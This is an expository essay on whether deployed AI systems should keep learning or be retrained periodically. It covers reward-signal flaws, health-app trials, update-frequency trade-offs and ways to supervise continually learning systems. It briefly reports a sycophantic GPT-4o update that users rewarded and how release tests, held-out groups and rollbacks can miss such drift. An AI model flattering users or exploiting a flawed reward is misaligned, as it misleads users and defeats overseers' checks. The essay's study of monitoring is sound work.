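The simplest reward model is a table with one entry for each situation and action. Mohammedalamen and Bowling list the conditions under which an agent using this model provably finds the best policy eventually. The number of situations must be finite or countable, the agent must be able to keep returning to all of them, and every action must have some chance of showing its reward. The monitor must also be truthful, showing either the correct reward or nothing.

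Real products often break the last condition. The editor plug-in that counts a suggestion as rejected after ten seconds reports a wrong reward when the reader is slow, though it could have reported none. A customer who thanks a chatbot for a booking that doesn't exist also gives a wrong reward. Behdin and colleagues mention a worn sensor whose readings corrupt what the agent learns. They also acknowledge that the proof assumes a Markov monitor, so its guarantee doesn't cover their own history model.

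A neural network can fill larger gaps than a table can, because it can apply what it learned about one plant to an unmonitored one. This let the simulated robot do nearly as well as possible in some settings where, in theory, the visible rewards were not enough to identify the best policy. But a robot that has earned rewards only for watering ferns might treat a cactus as if it needed just as much water. Mohammedalamen and Bowling call this overgeneralisation and found that it led to undesirable behaviour.

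Their remedy is to train several reward models and give the most weight to the pessimistic ones. Suppose five models estimate the reward for watering the cactus at 1, 1, 0.8, −0.5 and −1. The average is 0.26, which favours watering. The average of the two lowest is −0.75, so a cautious agent leaves the cactus alone. This works if the models give different estimates in unfamiliar cases, but if they all make the same mistake, the agent will be confident in a wrong estimate.

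Even a perfectly accurate average can lead to the wrong action. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, describe an agent with two objectives whose score is the lower of its two totals. We can think of the objectives as two customers the agent must serve fairly. Its first action gives 4 points to one customer at random, and its second gives 4 points to whichever customer it chooses. If it can see who received the first 4 points, it gives the next 4 to the other customer and always scores 4.

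Now suppose the agent no longer sees the rewards and relies on a reward model. The model correctly predicts that each customer gets 2 points from the first action on average, which is no help in deciding whom to serve next. The agent chooses wrongly half the time and averages a score of 2. A different route would have given both customers 3 points every time. Vamplew and Foale therefore recommend that if the rewards will be unavailable after release, developers should train the policy with the reward model's estimates from the start. (This agent needs to see its rewards even if its policy is frozen, because it uses them to keep track of who is ahead.)

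### Learning from very few rewards

Two health apps that send prompts to people's phones had to learn from far less data than Cursor or Lyft collects. Both learned while their clinical trials were running.

| | Oralytics | HeartSteps |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Better tooth brushing | More walking |
| Participants | 79, with usable data from 72 | 91 |
| Period | 70 days | 90 days in the analysis |
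| Decisions per day | 2 | 5 |
| Reward based on | Brushing quality | Steps in the next 30 minutes |
| Update | Weekly, from everyone's data | Nightly, separately for each person |

Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe the Oralytics trial in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*. The trial recruited people from dental clinics in Los Angeles and gave them electric toothbrushes with sensors. Twice a day, a reinforcement learning agent decided whether to send each person a prompt before their usual brushing time.

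*Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* (2024) defines brushing quality as the seconds spent brushing minus the seconds spent pressing too hard, up to a limit of 180. Without the limit, the agent could earn more by getting people to brush for too long. The reward also includes a penalty for the later effects of prompts. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022) explains that the designers use the adjusted reward for learning but still judge the algorithm by brushing quality. They can therefore notice if the adjustments have made the agent worse at its real task.

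One person's data may be too noisy to learn from. Suppose brushing times vary with a standard deviation of 60 seconds and a prompt adds 5 seconds on average. If the agent sends prompts on half of the 140 occasions, the standard error of the estimated benefit is 2 × 60/√140, or about 10 seconds, which is too large to detect the benefit reliably. Pooling the data from all 72 people reduces the standard error to about 1.2 seconds, which is small enough to detect it.

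Combining people's data in this way is called pooling. Its drawback, as Gazi and colleagues note, is that it pushes decisions towards what suits the average person. In a simulation based on the trial, Trella and colleagues found that average brushing quality was slightly higher with pooling (69.7 seconds) than with separate learning (69.4 seconds). People at the 25th percentile did about equally well either way.

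Technical failures also reduced the data. The learning service went down twice for two days, affecting 23 participants the first time and 24 the second. During these outages, the app followed the prompt schedule it had already downloaded. If brushing or app data were missing or malformed, the system stored the record but didn't learn from it. This is a sensible rule for any product that depends on sensors.

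### Giving the prompt its due

Someone who brushes well after a prompt might have done so anyway. Oralytics and HeartSteps randomise each decision to send a prompt, so their teams can estimate its effect by comparing similar occasions with and without one. Both apps use variants of Thompson sampling, in which the agent keeps a range of plausible values for the benefit of a prompt and sends the prompt with a probability equal to the chance that the benefit is positive. As the agent becomes more certain, it sends more prompts where they help and fewer where they don't, but some randomness remains, so the teams can still make the comparison.

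HeartSteps keeps the probability of sending a walking suggestion between 20% and 80% (Ghosh, Kim and colleagues, 2023, *Did we personalize?*). Even when the agent strongly favours a suggestion, it withholds it about one time in five, so it keeps producing evidence about both choices. HeartSteps also requires a larger expected benefit to send a message when someone has had many recently, since today's message might make them ignore tomorrow's.

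Prompts also have to arrive at the right time. Oralytics relied on the brushing times people gave before the trial, and *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026) points out that such times can stop matching people's actual habits. If someone who used to brush at nine now brushes at seven, a prompt at eight comes too late. The agent might conclude that prompts don't work for this person when the problem is the schedule.

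### Testing whether the agent learned anything

An agent that keeps updating can appear to have learned someone's preferences when it has only responded to chance variation. Its estimates on successive days use mostly the same data, so an early fluke can look like a steady pattern for weeks. Ghosh and colleagues developed a resampling test to detect this.

They fit a model of each participant's behaviour to the trial data, set the benefit of a message to zero, and run the learning algorithm on this simulated person 500 times, keeping recorded circumstances such as location the same. If the simulated runs often look as personalised as the real one, the apparent learning may be due to chance.

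In HeartSteps, 63 people had enough data for the main test. For 18 of them, the agent had favoured the same choice at least 90% of the time. This is weak evidence that messages helped, because about 20% of the simulated trials had a more extreme count even though messages had no benefit in any of them.

The details were more encouraging. The agent favoured sending messages for 17 of the 18, and no simulated trial had that many. When each was tested individually, 13 of the 18 had patterns that rarely arose by chance. But Ghosh and colleagues treat the analysis as exploratory and split the cases by direction to refine the first result, so a new trial would provide firmer evidence.

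They also tested which information the agent had used. For 39 of 60 people, more than in any simulated trial, its estimates consistently depended on how much the person's recent step counts had varied. The designers had also expected the estimates to depend on how much people used the app, but they found no sign of that beyond chance.

Trella and colleagues applied the method to 16 situations in Oralytics. It supported the agent's conclusion that prompts helped in the evening if someone had been brushing poorly, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. In a similar morning situation with more frequent prompts, a graph of the estimated benefit rose over the trial and looked like successful learning, but the simulated runs in which prompts had no benefit produced much the same graph.

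The test checks whether an agent found a real pattern. It doesn't measure how much the agent improved anyone's health, and Trella and colleagues leave the health results to a separate analysis. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024) adds that every participant received Oralytics. Because the prompts were randomized, the researchers can tell whether a prompt helps, but they would need a group whose policy stayed fixed to tell whether the weekly updates helped.

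### Who gets to respond

More data reduces noise but does not correct for missing people. Suppose a chatbot gives a plain answer to 10,000 users and a flattering one to another 10,000. The plain answer satisfies 70% of its users and the flattering one 60%. Most people press nothing, but people who like the flattering answer are unusually keen to say so:

| | Plain answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
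| Satisfied users | 7,000 | 6,000 |
| Share of them who press thumbs-up | 1% | 3% |
| Thumbs-ups | 70 | 180 |
| Dissatisfied users | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Share of them who press thumbs-down | 1% | 1% |
| Thumbs-downs | 30 | 40 |
| Positive share of ratings | 70% | 82% |

The worse answer has higher ratings. With a hundred times as many users, the percentages would be the same, and the developer would be even more confident in the wrong answer.

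If the developer knew the response rates, it could correct the result by dividing the 180 thumbs-ups by 0.03 and the 40 thumbs-downs by 0.01, which recovers the 6,000 satisfied and 4,000 dissatisfied users. But it can't work out these rates from the button presses alone. It would have to survey a random sample of users, including those who pressed nothing, and try hard to get an answer from most of them.

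A different bias arises because people can respond only to what the agent shows them. Say a feed has shown cooking videos only to keen cooks, who make up 10% of its users and click on half of the videos. Everyone else would click on 5%. A new model that has no data on who the keen cooks are would learn from the log that cooking videos get a 50% click rate, but the rate across all users would be 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 5% = 9.5%. Making a small share of recommendations at random would reveal the error, as would keeping the probability of each action from getting too close to 0 or 1, as HeartSteps does.

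### A checklist for the signal

| Condition | Evidence a team needs |
|---|---|
| The reward arrives in time | The delay before it arrives, compared with how often the agent updates and how fast conditions change |
| It covers enough actions and people | The share of actions with a reward, broken down by type of action and user, and a survey of people who gave none |
| The noise is tolerable | The margin of error on an action's benefit, and a resampling test if the agent personalises |
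| The action earned it | An experiment that randomises the action, or switches the whole market if users affect one another |
| Raising it improves the outcome | Past experiments that measured both, with changes similar to those the agent will make |

Lyft records a fare for every completed ride soon after the trip. Individual fares vary a lot, but there are enough of them to average. Lyft used a switchback experiment to test the effect of its matches. Fares are close to the outcome if the aim is to raise drivers' earnings, but a company also needs separate measures for riders. With those checks, fares are good enough to learn from, though constant updates may or may not be worthwhile.

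**An accepted suggestion.** Programmers react to a particular suggestion within seconds, and Cursor collects so many reactions that noise is a minor problem. Coverage is less complete because the model gets no reaction when it shows nothing. The last condition is the hardest to meet, as GitHub found when it optimised Copilot for acceptance. Acceptance is therefore a reasonable reward for learning when to interrupt, but a team that wants to use it to improve the code itself should first check whether higher acceptance in past tests came with more code that worked and that people kept.

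**A thumbs-up** arrives quickly and belongs to a particular answer, but few people respond, and those who do may not be typical users. The GPT-4o update also gives direct reason to doubt that thumbs-ups meet the last condition. On this evidence, a thumbs-up is not good enough to be the main reward for an agent that keeps learning. A developer who wants to give it a smaller role should first survey users who pressed nothing and have experts check whether the answers with the most thumbs-ups are also the most accurate.

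## When does continuing to learn beat occasional retraining?

A team with a reward it can trust must still choose between updating the policy constantly and retraining it occasionally. Behdin and colleagues favour constant updating when a system keeps receiving feedback, gets worse without intervention, and is costly or slow to retrain. These criteria are sensible, but they omit the cost of constant updating and how fast the system gets worse. A policy that loses 1% of its reward in a year needs little more than an annual retrain, while one that loses 1% in a day needs much more frequent updates. If monthly retraining is too slow, weekly retraining may be enough.

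### Tracking one number

The simplest version of the problem has an agent that must estimate a single changing number, such as what drivers earn per hour at an airport. At each step, the true value moves up or down at random, with variance q. The agent then observes the new value with some noise, which has variance s, and moves its estimate a fraction a of the way towards the observation:

new estimate = old estimate + a × (observation − old estimate).

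This has the same form as Lyft's update. A smaller step size a averages out more of the noise but reacts more slowly to real changes.

Let D be the average squared error just before each observation. The update shrinks the old error to (1 − a) of its size and adds a times the noise, and then the true value drifts again. In the long run these effects balance, so

D = (1 − a)²D + a²s + q,

which gives

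D = (q + a²s)/(a(2 − a)).

The table uses s = 1 and q = 0.0001. It compares constant updating with exact refits, which set the estimate to the true value and keep it fixed until the next refit. After each refit, the error grows by q at every step, so refitting every N steps gives an average error of about qN/2.

| Approach | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Constant updating, a = 0.01 | 0.010 |
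| Constant updating, a = 0.1 | 0.053 |
| Constant updating, a = 0.001 | 0.051 |
| Exact refit every 50 steps | 0.0025 |
| Exact refit every 200 steps | 0.010 |
| Exact refit every 1,000 steps | 0.050 |
| Exact once, then frozen | Grows without limit, passing 0.010 after 100 steps |

A step size of 0.01 is close to the best choice here, which is roughly √(q/s), where q is the drift variance and s is the noise variance. Exact refits beat continual learning at that step size if they happen more often than every 200 steps, or about every eight days if a step is an hour. In general, the break-even interval is about 2√(s/q) steps. Multiplying the drift variance by 100 shortens it to about 20 steps, and multiplying the noise variance by 100 lengthens it to about 2,000. A noisier reward is therefore a reason to retrain less often and to update in smaller steps.

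If the true value doesn't drift, constant updating with a = 0.01 still has an error of about 0.005, because the agent keeps reacting to noise. Freezing is better in this case if the frozen estimate is exact, since it then has no error.

This comparison favors retraining because it assumes an exact refit. A refit that used the same noisy observations would be much less accurate. Averaging roughly the last 170 observations, which is about the best window here, gives an error of 0.0115 on the day of the refit, already worse than constant updating. If the drift and the noise are normally distributed, no method that uses only these observations can do better in the long run than constant updating with the best step size.

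So retraining can do better in this comparison only if it uses better information, which it often does in practice. A team that retrains every month can wait for slow outcomes, remove faulty records and pay experts to check a sample. An agent that updates within hours has to learn from whatever data has arrived by then.

Sudden changes alter the break-even point. Suppose the value jumps once and then stays constant. With a = 0.01, constant updating takes about 69 steps to close half the gap, and the extra squared error over the whole recovery equals that of about 50 steps at the full gap. Exact refits every N steps leave the full gap in place for N/2 steps on average, so they have less error if N is below about 100. A team that noticed the jump and refitted immediately could beat both if it had enough data from after the jump.

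All these figures ignore the resources that updates use, and they assume that one step size suits everything the agent has to learn and that the agent gets an observation at each step whatever it does. A real policy has many parts that change at different speeds, and its team rarely knows s or q in advance, so the step size is easy to get wrong. A step size ten times too large or too small makes the error five times as big, and exact refits then beat continued learning if they come more often than about every 1,000 steps.

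### Exploration, forgetting and loss of plasticity

An agent that learns from its own actions has to keep trying actions that do not look best. If it does this 5% of the time, and those actions earn 20% less on average, it loses 1% of its reward for as long as it keeps learning. A team that retrains every ten weeks could explore only in the last week before each retrain, which would reduce the average loss to 0.1%. But the team would have much less data to learn from and might notice a change weeks late. The better choice again depends on how fast the best actions change.

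Constant updating can also erase information that is still useful. If each step in the example is a day, an observation from a year ago keeps only 2.6% of its original influence. That is fine for steady drift, but it works badly for patterns that recur each year, such as the Christmas season. A refit on two years of data could use last December's records directly.

Neural networks have a more severe version of this problem, catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data damages what the network learned from old data. Retrained models can forget too, since teams often train only on recent records. In *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems*, Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre (2025) propose a way to measure how well a retrained recommender keeps old patterns and how quickly it picks up new ones. They point out that a single test on past data gives only a snapshot,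 so it can't show how the model will behave when an old pattern returns.

Loss of plasticity, where a network gradually stops being able to learn anything new, is a separate problem from forgetting, which worsens results on old tasks. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated it with a sequence of thousands of learning tasks built from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. (Behdin and colleagues cite a 2024 version.) The networks learned the later tasks less well, and the loss could be severe, even though new tasks are where a continual learner is supposed to have its advantage.

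Their remedy, continual backpropagation, trains the network as usual but periodically resets a few little-used parts to new starting values. This solved the problem in their supervised experiments and in a preliminary reinforcement learning experiment. They also discuss earlier evidence of a "primacy bias" in reinforcement learning, where what an agent learns early can harm its later learning.

The cause of plasticity loss is still under study. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* and similar papers, whose explanations include neurons that go dormant and changes in the curvature of the training loss. *Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2024) treats plasticity loss and forgetting together, which makes sense because a fix for one can worsen the other. For example, resetting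 part of a network makes room for new learning but may also delete something the network needed.

A company avoids loss of plasticity if it trains a new network from scratch each time. If it continues from the old weights instead, it can still run into the problem, though perhaps later if it makes fewer updates. Thousands of separate image tasks in sequence are also harsher than the gradual changes most products face, so I wouldn't assume that a code model updated every two hours will stop learning within a year. But a test lasting a few weeks could easily miss the problem.

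### Other teams need the policy to stand still

An agent that keeps learning can also cause problems for people who don't work on it. Sébastien Martin, who helped build Lyft's matching algorithm, told Kellogg Insight that continual learning complicates other teams' experiments. If the pricing team tests a new fare, it wants everything else to stay the same, but the matching algorithm keeps changing during the test.

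Suppose the pricing team cuts fares from the airport. The matching algorithm learns to send fewer drivers there because they now earn less, so riders wait longer. The team then measures the combined effect of lower fares and longer waits. It may want this combined result, since the algorithm would also respond to a permanent cut. But the team can't tell how much of any change in bookings came from the fare, and the effect may keep changing as the algorithm learns. If the algorithm were updated only once a week, the team could finish a short test between updates.

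Martin also asked how people can keep improving an algorithm if they lose track of what it is doing. Azagirre and colleagues still had to improve theirs by hand, because an early version left out some of the complexities of Lyft's marketplace and recommended poor matches in a significant number of cases. They expect that engineers may need to update the algorithm regularly as the platform changes. Constant learning adjusts the driver values, but it does not add a new type of ride to the model.

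Online learning also makes experiments more expensive to run. According to *Methodologies for Improving Modern Industrial Recommender Systems* (2023), a recommender with one holdout model, one baseline and four experimental models would need six sets of computers to train them all online. Frequent updates also depend on a steady stream of data, so they are more vulnerable to technical failures. The paper advises teams to adopt online learning only once their models are good and hard to improve further, because until then it slows down more valuable work.

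Good engineering can contain the failures. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a fleet of 96 robots learning from their shared experience had a local fault every 22 minutes on average. The training system restarted the failed parts while the other robots carried on, and faults accounted for only 1.3% of total robot time. But a team has to build such a system before it can benefit from the faster updates.

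A policy that keeps changing can also make it harder for the people who depend on it to plan. *Long-run User Value Optimization in Recommender Systems through Content Creation Modeling* (2022) describes a model that scores content producers, partly to decide how many people see their work. If the scores are unstable, producers may not invest in good material, because they can't predict whether it will reach anyone. Weekly retraining performed reasonably well in the deployed versions.

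### How often recommenders benefit from an update

Several studies of recommenders have compared update frequencies directly. Most of these recommenders use supervised learning to predict clicks or purchases, so they don't have all the problems of an agent that learns from reward. But the studies show how quickly a frozen model can start to perform worse than an updated one.

Egg (2021), in *Online Learning for Recommendations at Grubhub*, compared no retraining, weekly retraining and daily retraining at a food delivery company. Weekly retraining raised the purchase rate by 2.5% over no retraining, and daily retraining raised it by 20.3%. Restaurants join and leave, tastes change, and a holiday can alter what people want for a single day, so a six-day-old model may miss many of these changes. The jump from weekly to daily is still surprisingly large, and Egg gives no margins of error.

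Grubhub then moved from retraining on a sliding window of past days to updating the existing model with only the newest day's data. With a 30-day window, each daily retrain mostly repeats the previous day's work. A typical job took three hours on a machine that cost $12 an hour, or about $1,080 a month for one model. In a test on 80 days of data, the incremental version did at least as well as full retraining.

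In the live results, the incremental system had a 20% higher purchase rate than the baseline and costs up to 45 times lower. If that baseline was the model without retraining, as in the first comparison, the incremental system gained about as much as ordinary daily retraining had. Most of the benefit to customers would then come from daily updates of either kind, and the incremental system would mainly save money. Saving money is a good reason to adopt it, but it is not the reason Behdin and colleagues give, which is that retraining gives up performance.

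A frozen model may get worse partly because its inputs are old, not only because its weights are. *X-split Argus* (2026) separates the two effects in a system that predicts clicks. The researchers kept the weights fixed but gave the model each user's latest history before every prediction. Its advantage over the company's existing system still shrank by about 0.05 percentage points for each day between training and testing, measured up to four days. The researchers chose to retrain daily on the latest three days of data. The model in use is still one to two days behind because each version takes time to prepare and release, and they think faster or online updates could help further.

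Some models benefit from updates within the hour. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025) reports tests on three datasets, scored by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive example, such as a click, above a random negative one. Over an hour, models without updates scored between 0.19% and 2.24% lower than models updated every ten minutes. Because the loss varied about twelvefold between datasets, a company has good reason to measure its own before adopting another company's update schedule.

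The same paper combines small, frequent updates with a full update every hour, because errors from the small updates accumulate. *Dynamic recommender system* (2012) found something similar with a much older kind of model: on logged film-style ratings, a complete refit was always more accurate than small online adjustments, but by at most about 1%. The adjusted model also stayed accurate for longer than a refit took to compute. Teams can therefore use constant small updates between refits.

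### What the deployments compared

None of this settles the question for agents that learn from reward, because the best-known deployments did not test it. Their published experiments used these comparisons:

| System | What the company tested | Control | Comparison still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyft's matching | Driver values updated every few seconds | Existing algorithm, without learned values | The same values, refitted weekly |
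| Cursor's Tab | Model trained on live acceptances | Previous Tab model | The same model, retrained monthly |
| Cursor's Composer | Model trained on live reactions | Not specified | The same model, retrained monthly |

Jain and Jackson and colleagues report improvements after training on live feedback, but retraining monthly on the same feedback might have produced much of the improvement. DiDi's simulation of three cities came closer to isolating the effect of continued learning. Values updated online beat a fixed network in two cities and lost in the third, but the two methods also differed in design.

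*Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the nearest test, in which a fleet of 16 two-armed robots learned eight tasks with a single shared policy. Four tasks involved restocking a grocery shop. The others, such as brewing tea and mixing cocktails, usually took three to five minutes each. A robot received a reward of 1 if it completed the task and 0 otherwise. People also sometimes stepped in to correct the robots.

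| Policy | New data from the robots | When the policy changed | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on human demonstrations | None | Never | 0.76 |
| RECAP, an earlier method | Two batches of about 60 robot-hours | After each batch | 0.85 |
| New method, offline stage only | None | Before the test only | 0.88 |
| New method, online | About 60 robot-hours | Every 50 training steps | 0.95 |

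RECAP is the closest to periodic retraining, and the online policy beat it with half as much new data. But the two policies used different learning algorithms. The online policy also started with recordings that RECAP did not use, including many hours of people deliberately exploring ways to fail.

The last two rows are a fairer comparison because the algorithm is the same, but the online policy both learned more often and had 60 extra robot-hours of data. To separate the effects of these two differences, Wang and colleagues would have needed to collect the same amount of data with the offline policy, retrain once with their own algorithm, and test the result. This comparison would be especially useful on the long tasks, where the online stage raised the score from 0.79 to 0.91.

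Another of their tests shows how much the algorithm matters. When they replaced their method of estimating values with an older one, the score was 0.84 offline and 0.88 online. The better algorithm therefore did as well without online learning as the older one did with it.

They also took two steps that probably limited forgetting. They drew about half of each training batch from the old recordings, and during the online stage they updated only the part of the policy that produces movements, leaving its vision and language parts fixed. A good continual learner may therefore keep much of its policy frozen.

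The online stage lasted four hours. The robots improved because they were still learning the tasks, not because the world had changed, so the experiment can't show whether they should have kept learning for a year. Wang and colleagues say that their simple update schedule may not suit long-term improvement. *Learning from Fleet Experience* has the same limitation. Its robots raised their success rate at packing phones from 79.2% to 98.3%, which is strong evidence for learning from deployment data but not for any particular update schedule.

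### A test with three arms

A company could answer this question for its own product by starting three copies of the same policy on the same day, then freezing one, retraining another on a schedule, and updating the third continually. The gap between the frozen and retrained copies would show the benefit of adapting at all, and the gap between the retrained and continually updated copies would show what constant updating adds.

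The second gap may be much smaller. Suppose a service has a million users, and the frozen copy earns £10.00 per user per month, the retrained copy £10.50 and the continual copy £10.55. Constant updating seems to be worth £550,000 a month when compared with the frozen copy, but it is worth only £50,000 a month more than monthly retraining. That £50,000 has to cover the costs of extra computing, staff and delays to other teams' experiments.

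For a fair test, all three copies need the same model and reward, and the two that learn should use the same algorithm and similar amounts of data. Each learning copy should collect data from its own users, because a method like Cursor's needs on-policy data. The frozen copy should still receive up-to-date inputs, as in *X-split Argus*, or the company will mistake the effects of old information for those of old weights. The company should also count the reward each copy loses through exploration.

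The result can depend on the retraining schedule. At Grubhub, constant updating would probably have looked very valuable compared with weekly retraining, but much less valuable compared with daily retraining. It would be better to test several intervals, as *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) does for sales forecasts. For daily data, that study compares ten schedules, from refitting every seven days to never refitting during the test period.

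A code editor could run this test fairly easily. If programmers accept 30% of suggestions, detecting a difference of 0.3 percentage points takes about 370,000 suggestions per copy, by a standard rule of thumb. The real number would be higher because suggestions to the same programmer are not independent, but Tab handles far more requests than that every day. Running the test for long enough is harder, because it should cover several retraining cycles and at least one period of unusual change, such as the release of a popular new library. It has to run much longer if the company wants to detect loss of plasticity.

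Ride-hailing is harder to test because all riders in a city share the same drivers. The company could switch a whole city between the three policies every few hours, but then the continual learner would control only a third of the periods. If it learned only from those, it would have less data than in normal use. If it learned from all of them, much of its data would come from matches the other policies made. Assigning each city to one policy for several months would avoid this problem, but there are so few cities, and they differ so much, that a one percent gain could easily go undetected.

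## How can a system that keeps learning be supervised?

The usual safety argument for freezing a policy is that a company can test it thoroughly before release. The company can list the ways the policy fails and measure its worst performance, and those results stay true until someone changes the policy. If the policy keeps learning, the results may no longer describe the version that users have.

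Behdin and colleagues reply that freezing an agent is not safer, because the world changes around a fixed policy. Either the policy gets worse or people have to change it, and both carry risks. They also cite the large body of research on safe reinforcement learning as a sign that safety requires adaptation. This evidence is weak, because much of that research is about restraining an agent while it learns, which would be useful whether or not learning is safer than freezing. They add that a learning agent may be able to adapt to new safety rules without being retrained from scratch. But an agent that learns a rule from penalties has to break it a few times first, so it is usually better to block the forbidden action directly.

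Both risks are real, and an example with invented numbers shows how to compare them. Suppose a frozen policy causes one extra bad outcome on its first day, two on its second, and so on until the company replaces it after 30 days, for a total of 465. A policy updated every five hours avoids this decline, but one update in 200 is faulty and causes 20 bad outcomes an hour until staff reverse it. Over 30 days, the company makes 144 updates and can expect 0.72 faulty ones. If staff reverse a faulty update within six hours, the expected total is about 86 bad outcomes, and learning is much safer. If they take three days, it is about 1,037, and freezing is safer. The risks are equal if staff take about 32 hours.

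The choice therefore depends on how fast a frozen policy goes wrong compared with how fast the company can detect a bad update. If a single mistake could be fatal, even quick detection may come too late, so the company has to stop bad updates before release.

### Before an update reaches everyone

A company can limit how far one update moves the policy. In Kongsilp's simulated shop, a limit would probably have slowed the overnight collapses enough for someone to notice the decline. But many small updates can still add up to a large change. If each update can raise a behaviour's share by one percentage point, a policy updated every five hours can raise it from 10% to 50% in just over eight days.

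Fixed limits on the policy itself prevent this. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, describe the limits in Oralytics, the toothbrushing app. The agent converts the estimated benefit x of a prompt into a probability of sending it:

ρ(x) = L + (U − L)/(1 + c·exp(−bx))ᵏ,

where L and U are the lowest and highest probabilities allowed, and b, c and k set the shape of the curve between them. The agent averages this over the plausible values of x. If L is 20% and U is 80%, no series of updates can make it prompt someone every time or never.

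Setting a range for each action is easy when there are only two, but a language model has too many possible answers for this. Developers can instead limit the model's average distance from a reference model, but a change that affects few people, like the targeted harm in the simulation by Williams and colleagues, may not raise the average enough to exceed the limit.

**Test suites.** Tests before release, like those each Composer checkpoint must pass, catch a model that has become worse at something they cover. The sycophantic GPT-4o passed because OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It did test for hallucination and deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to block a launch. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users.

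Tests can also miss a slow decline if the company compares each checkpoint only with the last one. A drop of 0.2 points might pass as noise, but at nearly five checkpoints a day the model could lose about a point a day. Comparing every checkpoint with one fixed older version as well would reveal the decline. Human testing is harder to fit into a five-hour cycle, because expert testers like those who sensed a problem with GPT-4o spend significant time with each new model.

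The company can then give the update to a small trial group. This catches crashes and anything users immediately dislike. It misses harmful behaviour that users like, as with GPT-4o, and it can easily miss rare harm. Suppose an update gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 10,000. A trial of 20,000 conversations would contain two cases on average, with a 14% chance of containing none. If only one affected user in ten complains, there is an 82% chance that the company receives no complaints. After a full release, with ten million conversations a day, the update would give dangerous advice about 1,000 times a day.

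Some faults appear only at a larger scale. Oralytics began with a pilot of 10 people, and its main trial then added about five participants every two weeks. As the trial grew, the learning system exceeded a limit on data requests and began receiving empty replies. The pilot was presumably too small to reach that limit.

OpenAI plans to let volunteers try some future updates before launch and comment on them. Volunteers could describe problems that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down can't express, but they may not be typical users.

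### After release

A trial compares a new policy with the one just before it. A held-out group, whose members keep a much older policy, can reveal changes that build up over many updates. Suppose each update raises the share of users who complain by 0.01 percentage points. A small trial would almost certainly miss that increase. After 200 updates, or about six weeks at Composer's pace, the share would be two percentage points higher, and a large enough held-out group would reveal the difference.

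In Kongsilp's longest runs, for example, comparison with a copy frozen on day 14 would have exposed the learner's later decline. Jackson and colleagues do not describe a held-out group for Composer. A held-out group can't reveal harm that both policies cause, and it works badly if the groups affect each other, as when riders share drivers. Its members also miss improvements, including safety fixes, so the company may have to update the group's policy occasionally, which restarts the comparison.

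A company should also watch measures that are not part of the reward. Examples are the share of answers containing "bye" at Meta and the share of responses with edits for Composer. These measures help only if someone has thought of the right thing to count. They also become less independent if the company uses them to choose between checkpoints, because each choice favours versions that score well by chance or by exploiting the measure. At least one measure, such as an occasional survey or expert review, is worth keeping out of routine release decisions.

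A **fallback policy** is a simpler or older policy that takes over when the learner fails. It works well if software can recognise the failure, as with a crash or missing data. Similarly, Uber's matching system relies less on its neural network when the network's predictions get worse. But a fallback won't start automatically if the agent is running smoothly and earning a high reward for the wrong behaviour.

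In that case someone has to notice the problem and order a rollback, which restores an earlier checkpoint but doesn't help people who have already followed bad advice. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o took about a day because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Composer goes through nearly five cycles in that time, so a company with a similar learner would have to pause training as well, or the next checkpoint could bring the fault back. It would also have to correct the reward and discard any data the fault had corrupted.

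### Monitoring in two health trials

*Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* describes how researchers supervised Oralytics and MiWaves, an app designed to help people aged 18 to 25 use less cannabis. MiWaves had 122 participants in 2024, each for 30 days. It decided twice a day whether to send a message and updated its policy daily. Both teams sorted possible problems by severity:

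| Severity | Kind of problem | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Harms participants' experience or makes the data unusable for research | Far too many prompts | Immediate attention |
| Yellow | Stops the agent from learning or personalising | Recent data on a participant is missing | Fallback, then a less urgent repair |
| Green | Could distort later analysis if nobody records it | The agent restarted after a crash | A record of the time, the people affected and the repair |

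MiWaves checked automatically for an unreasonable number of prompts, while Oralytics staff checked by hand. Both also checked that the probability of a prompt stayed within its limits.

Oralytics had two fallbacks for choosing prompts. Every morning, it prepared a schedule for the next 70 days, and a phone that lost contact with the system followed the last schedule it had received. The schedule used current information about the person for the first day. For the rest of the first two weeks, it used their latest brushing average and assumed that they had not opened the app. After that, each prompt had a 50% chance of being sent. If the system couldn't build a schedule, every prompt had that same 50% chance. Random prompts are not personalised, but they keep the treatment going and give researchers data they can still analyse.

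Neither trial found a case of too many or too few prompts from the agent. What went wrong was mostly ordinary software:

- Oralytics lost the connection to its own database three times, for reasons the team had not yet found, and sent random prompts instead.
- MiWaves ran short of memory twice, which crashed the learning system. The team added memory and a warning, which later went off once.
- Staff removed fraudulent participants on the first day of MiWaves, but nobody told the learning system. It then gave some people the treatment meant for someone else, until the team fixed the fault within a day.
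- When MiWaves participants travelled to another time zone, the system sometimes received empty or duplicate records. This affected under 3% of decisions, and the agent excluded them from its updates.

Checks on the agent alone would have missed one failure in Oralytics. Staff noticed that only a few participants had any prompts scheduled. The agent was working correctly, but another program had not waited long enough for the agent's schedules and had sent blank ones to some phones.

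*Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) warns that without monitoring, failures in such systems can spread quickly and silently. An agent that keeps learning adds to this danger because bad data from one day can change its policy the next. In Oralytics, which pooled everyone's data, one person's faulty record could have changed the prompts sent to others.

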